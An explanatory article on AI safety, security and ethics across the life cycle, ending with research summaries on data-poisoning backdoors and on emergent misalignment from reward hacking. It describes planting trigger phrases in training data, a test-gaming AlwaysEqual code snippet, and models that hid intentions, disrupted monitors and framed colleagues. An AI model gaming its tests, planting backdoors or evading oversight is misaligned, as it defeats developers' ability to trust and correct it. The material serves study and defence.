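# AI safety and security across a system's life cycle, and how they differ from AI ethics

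## What safety, security and ethics mean, and the stages of an AI system's life

AI safety, AI security and AI ethics are overlapping fields concerned with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI safety deals with systems that fail or pursue the wrong goals. AI security deals with attackers who break into AI systems, steal them or manipulate them. AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, accountability and respect for rights. Researchers and governments disagree about the boundaries between these fields, partly because each developed in a different profession. In particular, an engineer who certifies brakes uses the word "safety" differently from a researcher who worries that future machines will escape human control.

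The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) defines an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots and the software that steers a car or scores a loan application.

### Risk, and what it takes to be safe

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five common technical meanings: an unwanted event (lung cancer, for a smoker), the cause of the event (smoking), its probability, its statistical expectation value, or the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Safety engineers usually mean the combination of likelihood and severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advice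 from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk the same way. It calls an event or activity that could cause harm a hazard. Driving in fog, for example, is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on how often a crash follows and how bad the crash is.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a rough single figure for risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives an example in an overview of its safety standard IEC 61508. A machine without protection would kill one person about every 10 years. Engineers add a safety function, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, which cuts the frequency by a factor of 80, to one death about every 800 years. The expected toll falls from 0.1 deaths a year to 0.00125 because deaths are less likely, though their severity is unchanged. The standard has four grades for such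 functions. The lowest divides the risk by between 10 and 100, and the highest by between 10,000 and 100,000.

One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same expected value, yet many people would work much harder to prevent the second. This is a reason to consider likelihood and severity separately, especially for AI, where some of the feared harms are rare and enormous.

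No calculation can settle whether the machine is safe at one death in 800 years. The IEC defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. Harold L. Davis wrote in *Public safety*, a 1976 *Physics Today* editorial about William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk*, that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it. Fearnley and Habli (2025) add in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that there is no universal standard of acceptability, because the criteria vary by industry and application, and choosing them requires a value judgement. For example, most societies tolerate a higher risk of death on a motorcycle than on an airliner.

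Anyone who calls an AI system safe makes two claims. The first is about how often and how badly the system does harm, which tests can check in principle. The second, often unstated, is about how much harm is acceptable and for whose benefit, which tests cannot settle.

### Three senses of "safety"

Engineers also restrict which harms count. The entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, limits the word to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, applies nearly the same list to AI, requiring that a safe system not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Fearnley and Habli describe the tradition's core harms as death, broken bones, burns and trauma, along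 with severe psychological injury. Safety researchers also study less obvious causes of harm, such as a cockpit display so crowded that the pilot reacts late. IEC 61508 applies this approach to emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and medical devices, and the related standard ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. A leaked diary or an unfairly refused loan is not a safety failure in this sense, however much it hurts the person affected. Safety in the engineering sense is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment.

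*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces a second usage of "safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most of what people can do, and about whether humans could keep such a system under control. In this catastrophic-risk sense, safety means preventing very large harms from advanced AI, such as an AI-enabled attack that causes mass casualties, or a permanent loss of human control.

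"Safety" can also mean preventing or reducing any harm from AI, including unfairness and loss of privacy. This is the widest sense, and Fearnley and Habli treat it as part of a gradual widening of the word. The senses can mix within one publication. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, without limiting the kind of harm. But their 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they note that it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed under the same title. Readers therefore have to check which harms a writer discusses to know what "AI safety" means in that text.

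### Security and the adversary

Security differs from safety because it involves an opponent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number S = CRC(*m*) that she computes from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, *m′*, and if CRC(*m′*) differs from S, he knows that noise has damaged the transmission. Eve, an attacker on the line, can defeat this check by altering *m*, computing a new checksum for her version and sending both to Bob. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her altered message.

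Unlike noise, an attacker such as Eve studies the defence. An AI system's average failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to its security, because an attacker will look for an input that breaks it.

Lin and colleagues use this difference to define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In their account, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use.

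Security specialists divide what an attacker can damage into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which NIST's glossary defines in its entry *security*. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people without authorisation. Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, with no improper changes. Availability means that authorised users can get information when they need it. Stealing the file that holds a trained model breaches confidentiality, as does getting a model to output private records from its training data. Data poisoning, which is planting material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves, is an attack on integrity. Flooding a chatbot with traffic until it stops answering is an attack on availability. All three can also fail by accident, as when a technician unplugs the wrong server. Lin and colleagues treat a failure as a security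 matter only if an adversary is involved, but NIST's glossary also has a broader definition that does not mention an adversary.

Researchers disagree about whether misuse is a safety or a security problem. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a hundred persuasive begging letters and get them, without breaking into anything and with the chatbot working as its makers built it to. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, so they treat deliberate misuse as a security problem. Bengio and colleagues put malicious misuse under safety and reserve security for technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks. Neither is wrong, but readers who move between the two will be confused. It is clearer to call the fraudster's case misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a working AI system to cause harm, and to keep "security" for attacks on the system. Some cases are both. A jailbreak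 is a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, and if the aim is to hurt somebody, it is an attack on the system and a step towards misusing it.

### Ethics

AI ethics is the study and practice of making AI fair, accountable, transparent and respectful of rights, including privacy. These terms also have working definitions, though less precise ones. According to NIST, fairness involves concern for equality and equity, which includes addressing harmful bias and discrimination. NIST distinguishes bias that comes from institutions and society, bias that comes from unrepresentative data or from calculation, and bias in how people interpret a system's output. All of these can occur without any intent to discriminate, so a lack of intent is little evidence that a system is unbiased. Removing bias does not guarantee fairness either, because a system can make predictions that are balanced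 across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

Bengio and colleagues define privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. Transparency is the extent to which people can find out about a system and its outputs, including whether they are dealing with one. Accountability means that someone answers for what the system does, and NIST treats transparency as a precondition for it. For example, a job applicant rejected by an AI system needs to know that a machine made the decision, and on what grounds, in order to contest it.

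The OECD places fairness and privacy under its principle on human rights and democratic values, gives transparency and accountability a principle each, and groups safety with security and robustness in a separate one. Lin and colleagues instead count bias as an AI safety concern because it is an unintended harm. Most disagreements over the boundary between safety and ethics begin with this choice of classification.

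### One car, four failures

A hypothetical self-driving car has four problems. It brakes late in fog, a hacker can take over its controls, it detects some pedestrians less reliably than others, and its cameras record everyone it passes.

Late braking in fog is a safety failure in the engineering sense, because it could physically injure someone and involves no attacker. US regulators are examining a case of this general kind. In July 2026 the Chinese outlet 快科技 (Kuai Keji), relaying a report by the news site Electrek, described their inquiry into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which covered about 3.2 million cars. The inquiry involved nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view.

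The hacked car is a security failure from the moment the intruder gets in, even if the car keeps driving normally. If the intruder then disables the brakes and the car hits someone, it is also a safety failure in the engineering sense. A safety flaw can also become a security vulnerability. For example, an attacker who knows that the car brakes late in fog could exploit that weakness.

If a car detects some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others, the problem should be treated as one of both safety and fairness from the start, because people may be injured and the injuries will fall unevenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car misses one in 1,000 wheelchair users and one in 10,000 other pedestrians, and that wheelchair users make up a fiftieth of the people it meets. The overall rate is then about 1.2 in 10,000. A safety team might accept that figure without learning that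 wheelchair users face ten times the risk of everyone else. An engineer who measures only the average will miss this unfairness and also misjudge how safe the car is.

Recording passers-by injures nobody, so it isn't a safety failure in the engineering sense. It is a privacy problem, which belongs to ethics, and security is involved only if someone steals the recordings. All four cases are safety failures if safety covers all harms, but none is if it covers only catastrophic risks, unless someone finds a way to hijack a great many cars at once.

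Accountability applies to all four. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, point out that for machines that act in the physical world, it must cover liability for injury and property damage as well as for mishandled information.

### The life of a language model

The OECD divides an AI system's life into seven phases, from planning to retirement, and stresses that they often repeat and need not come in order. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, shows what happens in each phase.

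The first stage is planning and design, when the developer decides what the model is for, who will use it and what it should refuse to do. NIST recommends starting safety work at this stage because early choices can prevent conditions that would later make the system dangerous. Next, the developer collects and processes data. Automated programs copy huge amounts of text from across the internet. Engineers and data workers then filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and may also remove private or copyrighted passages, doing much of this work by hand.

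Building the model is the third phase, and the least like ordinary programming, because nobody writes grammar rules or facts into the model. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first and most expensive part of this phase, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The process runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights then contain what the network has learned about language and the world, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

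Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score can reflect the preferences of people who compare answers, or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works or a sum is right.

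The OECD lists testing as a separate phase, but developers usually alternate between testing and post-training until the model meets their specifications. They give it exams and programming tasks, and they use red teams, people who search for inputs that make it misbehave. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use or what risk it will pose there.

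Before release, the model has to become part of a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. If the software lets the model use tools and act with little human supervision, the system is an agent. The developer can then offer access over the internet and keep the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

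During operation, people use the system while the developer monitors it for problems, gathers feedback and issues updates, many of which involve more training. Retirement is the last phase, though the OECD notes that the decision to retire a system can come at any point during operation. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, ending with monitoring and updates rather than retirement. Retirement gets little attention elsewhere too, perhaps because withdrawing software looks harmless.

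### Where a fault enters and where it shows

A fault can enter in one phase and go unnoticed until a later one. The car that brakes late in fog may have learned from pictures taken mostly on clear days, which would be a mistake in data collection. If the test drives were also in sunshine, nobody will notice until a customer drives into fog. The Tesla inquiry raises the possibility that a fault entered during design. According to 快科技, Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was dropping the forward radar from two models and relying on cameras, and the regulator was asking for internal documents about radar. As of July 2026, the regulator had not decided whether to close the case or press for a recall.

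Engineers knew this pattern long before machine learning. The IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, whose causes include wrong specifications, software errors and human mistakes. Wear affects machines individually, while a software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only under certain conditions. The IEC also reports a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems in chemical plants and machinery failed. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15% and in installation in 6%, so nearly two-thirds of the failures originated before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and none of it concerns AI, so the percentages do not apply to AI systems, though the mechanism probably does. Faults in AI systems can also be harder to find, because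 they may be in the weights, which engineers cannot simply read.

Faults can also get worse as they pass from one component to the next. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street, for which the operator later paid a settlement of several million dollars. The software that interprets the scene misclassified what had happened, so the planning software started to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, so the planner might well have passed a test on its own.

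Faults are harder to trace to their source because different companies often handle different stages of a system's development. One company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, without having trained the model or seen its training data. Rule-makers tend to focus on the later phases. Researchers at MIT used a language model to review a collection of AI governance documents and found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and in operation, rather than at data collection. These counts reflect how much attention each phase gets, not how dangerous it is, and some management standards do assign safety work to every phase. Still, a regulator who examines only the finished product can see where faults appear but may learn little about their origin.

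An investigator can put the same five questions to any AI failure, whichever field claims it:

1. Where did the fault enter? The answer is a phase of the life cycle, and sometimes more than one.
2. Where did it show? A long gap between entry and discovery usually means that several people had a chance to notice and did not.
3. Was there an attacker? If so, did the attacker interfere with the system, or simply use a working one to do harm?
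4. Who was harmed, and how? Injury, unfair treatment and loss of privacy call for different remedies, and the people harmed may never have used the system.
5. What could have caught it? Candidates include a better test, a check on the data, a filter, an outside audit, or a person with the authority to stop the release.

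## Collecting data: a few hundred planted documents

Developers train language models on text that strangers have posted online, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing a future model. Attackers exploit this through data poisoning, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular phrase or other cue, called the trigger.

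Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so large models looked hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested the attack on models they had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose, and nobody was harmed.

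### How a phrase becomes a trigger

In pre-training, a network repeatedly predicts the next token, meaning the next word or fragment of a word. Each planted document in the study opened with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. Before training on these documents, the network predicts sensible text after the phrase. When gibberish follows instead, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make gibberish slightly more likely after that phrase. One document changes very little, but after a few hundred, the phrase alone triggers gibberish. Clean documents probably do little to undo the link because they almost never contain the phrase.

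Gibberish is harmless to study, though an attacker could use it, for example, to make models useless on certain websites. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the team chose it because success is easy to measure, even in a model straight after pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

### 72 models and 250 documents

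Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

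They then gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the outputs' perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

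The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The table compares that with the number of documents an attacker would need if the old assumption of 0.1% were right.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
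| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, attacking the largest model took the same amount of work as attacking the smallest. It would have taken about 22 times as much if the percentage of poisoned data mattered. The defender had to find one poisoned token in 620,000 instead of one in 29,000. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant something. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this may offset the extra clean text.

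The pattern also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### How far the result extends

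The number of poisoned documents does not determine the effect of every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the general loss of quality in poisoned models and found that it grows with the poisoned share of the data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fine-tuning attack in which 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000. It concludes that the percentage mattered in that attack. The comparison is narrow, since both mixtures were 40% poisoned and the smaller one may already have contained more poisoned examples than the attack needed.

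Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviours an attacker could want. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous one, in which a backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Their main experiments planted roughly 500,000 documents, which made up 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens. When they cut this to 2,500 documents, the agent ran the malicious command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, and they tried this only once. Those 2,500 documents were short, with about 500,000 tokens in total. That is slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish, so a similar amount of planted text was far less effective.

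Whether a backdoor survives post-training is less clear. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German when triggered, and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate fell almost to zero in a smaller open model. These tests favoured the defender because the new examples directly countered the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does may have no such examples.

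Hu and colleagues put their models through a full course of clean post-training, and the backdoor survived. In the version that worked best, the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request. With 32 attempts per prompt, the attack succeeded at least once on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend when they planted text favouring one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. The trends may differ because Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. All these models are small by current standards, so neither trend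 can safely be extended to the largest ones.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Diluting poisoned data with clean data made little difference in the pre-training study, and in fine-tuning it can backfire. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The researchers told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these replies alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these in the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

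Number lists can pass on a habit of speaking German through what researchers call subliminal learning, which seems to require that both copies start from the same weights. The dilution effect does not depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained a simple image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5% as 7.

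Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could be the reason for the German. Training favours the task, which takes up much more of the text than a name does, and an ordinary conversation contains no number task to set the habit off. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the fraction *L* of the habit that appears when the trigger is present:

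L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is little evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison can work without clean data, as it did in one of their models.

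The language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poison. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. Clean text may have mattered less in the pre-training study because each planted document contained its own contrast, with normal writing before the trigger and gibberish after it. Still, a developer who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

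### What could have caught it

One defence is to prefer trusted sources and keep provenance records, which show where each document came from. These records usually identify a website, but a website can carry text from people who do not run it, such as public comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data, using simulations to avoid posting anything harmful. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The combined rate is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the original study, so 250 of them might not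 be enough.

Filtering is the next chance to remove the poison, but a filter has to find nearly all of it. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90%, 250 remain. Removing everything unusual would also discard a lot of legitimate text. Gibberish is probably among the easier poisons to remove. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the training documents, as some developers do, removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that resembled technical documentation.

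Some newer filters therefore assess a document by its likely effect on the model. The method in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how each example would change the weights, while *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts bad behaviour from the data before training begins. That system found harmful examples in a dataset that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. These filters still face the problem Clarke and colleagues identified, that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still leave a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

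Testing after training can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to construct a likely trigger never found the real one. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A real investigator couldn't be sure the list included the trigger, particularly if the trigger was a long phrase or a topic of conversation.

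Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is a fair point about a developer who kept the data and has time to search it, but it applies less well to a company that downloads an open-weight model and usually cannot see the training data.

### An attack, or just bad data

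Poisoning is a security failure that enters during data collection and usually appears only in operation, when somebody uses the trigger. It differs from misuse because the attacker interferes with the system itself. An attack like this one damages both the integrity of the data and the availability of the model, which produces gibberish when triggered. It becomes a safety failure in the engineering sense if the output leads to injury or damage, for example because a hospital relies on the model for dosage instructions. The people harmed would most likely be users who never saw the planted text and could not check for it.

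Training data can also be bad without an attacker. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, the research organisation FAR.AI distinguishes deliberate contamination from "imperfect data curation", in which biases enter the data without malicious intent. Possible examples are the self-driving car that brakes late in fog and a model that makes worse decisions about groups its data barely covers. The fault enters at the same stage as poisoning, but it is easier to find and fix. A test drive in fog would reveal the late braking, and more pictures of foggy roads should help correct it.

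## Training: a model that learned to cheat on its tests

A model can go wrong in training even when nobody has tampered with its data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming exercises and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and "emergent misalignment" means bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated tasks.

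### Passing a test without doing the task

When a model practises programming through reinforcement learning, automatic tests usually determine its score. The model writes a program, and the training software runs it on a few inputs with known answers. If the results match, the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write similar programs. This works as long as only a correct program can pass.

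Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. One test checks that the function returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and another that it returns 5 for the list 5, 2. A model could submit this:

```
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def largest(numbers):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The function doesn't use the list. It returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so the comparisons with 9 and 5 both succeed. This useless program gets full marks, while an honest attempt with one small bug would score lower.

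This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing the task that the signal should measure. It can also occur when the signal is users' approval. A 2016 research agenda listed reward hacking as a safety problem, and it is still common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documents released with recent frontier models show those models doing it.

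### How the model learned the shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally, so MacDiarmid and colleagues first made sure that their model knew some shortcuts. They used two methods, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe and reproduce in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The first was to explain the shortcuts in the model's instructions. The second was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, papers and blog posts that treat something as fact. In this case the documents described three shortcuts: using the AlwaysEqual trick, making the program quit early with a code that signals success, and using a configuration file to interfere with the testing software.

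The model then practised on programming exercises where these shortcuts worked. IBTimes UK reported in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* that the exercises were real ones from the development of Claude. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also hid its intentions and cooperated with malicious users in other evaluations, though nobody had trained or told it to. It sometimes interfered with the tools people used to oversee it. MacDiarmid told *Time* that when a user asked for help because their sister had drunk bleach, the model replied that it was no big deal.

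### How often the misbehaviour appeared

Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not published Claude's weights or its training exercises. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore repeated it with open models and published their code. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, a family of models whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

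Training on about 70,000 synthetic documents taught the models the shortcuts. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific shortcuts 25–30% of the time, up from 0–7%. They still rarely used them without encouragement. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models did use them without encouragement, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat this way.

The researchers then gave the Olmo models six evaluations adapted from the Anthropic study. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in four of them and the average for all six. The researchers trained each model twice, with different random starting conditions.

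| Model and run | Questions from an earlier misalignment study | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages depend heavily on one evaluation. In the first run of the 7B model, framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, and the model behaved acceptably at least 94% of the time in the other evaluations. Compared with baseline models that went through the same training with the shortcuts closed off, the increase was statistically significant for the 32B model but less clear for the 7B model, because the 7B baseline had also drifted towards misalignment.

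When the researchers instead described the shortcuts in the instructions and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. The most misaligned of these runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4%, and the larger GPT-OSS model hardly changed. In a further experiment, the researchers mistakenly combined the documents with the instructions, and the same model cheated but scored as less misaligned than before. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models in their experiments consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently develop wider misalignment.

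Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted smaller models' gibberish or misread questions as misalignment. They switched to a stricter grader that flagged only clear signs such as deception, power-seeking or deliberate harm, which lowers the misalignment rates.

### Why cheating might spread

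The proposed explanation is that training changes more than the model's programming habits. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about people, and in that text someone who cheats is also more likely to lie or betray a colleague. Rewarding the model for cheating may therefore teach it to act like the kind of assistant that cheats, which would make it more likely to lie and betray as well.

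This explanation implies that cheating should do less damage if the model has permission, since a person who takes an allowed shortcut isn't dishonest. Researchers have tested this with inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to present the shortcut as acceptable. The model still cheats and earns the reward. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to cheat without such instructions, and models that never learned to cheat showed no increase. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as those that never cheated.

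*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a general belief would work as well as an instruction. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked directly, maintained it in debate and described its own cheating more favourably, but the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the character explanation, in which the model's view of cheating decides the outcome. An instruction may work better because it gives an immediate reason for the cheating in every training example, making training less likely to change the model's character to account for it.

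The remedy has also been less reliable elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment, but when Golechha and colleagues compared six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, the models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because they tested only one model this way and later suspected that a training setting had suppressed misalignment. Permitting cheating also does not stop it. Models learned to cheat fastest when the instructions encouraged it, and a developer who wants working programs still has to fix the tests.

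### Penalties, and repairs after training

A more obvious remedy is to deduct points when an automatic monitor detects cheating, but Hu, Ward and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because undetected cheating still earns full marks. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

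Developers could also do nothing specific about the cheating and rely on the ordinary post-training that makes a model polite and harmless. This would probably improve the model's conversation more than its conduct as an agent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that act on what they believe their grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*; full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work. They note that such a model may try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat but reason about graders when it works as an agent, because agent tasks resemble its training tasks. Training on conversations could then teach the model what earns approval in conversations and leave its behaviour elsewhere much the same. A developer who tested the retrained model only by chatting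 with it would probably think the cheating had been fixed.

### Was the cheating arranged?

Critics can fairly object that the Anthropic team set the model up to cheat by teaching it the shortcuts and then choosing exercises where they worked. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the study, told *Time* that Anthropic tries to find the shortcuts in its training exercises but cannot guarantee that it finds them all. Golechha and colleagues also defend the design as a minimal intervention, because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training data and may already have.

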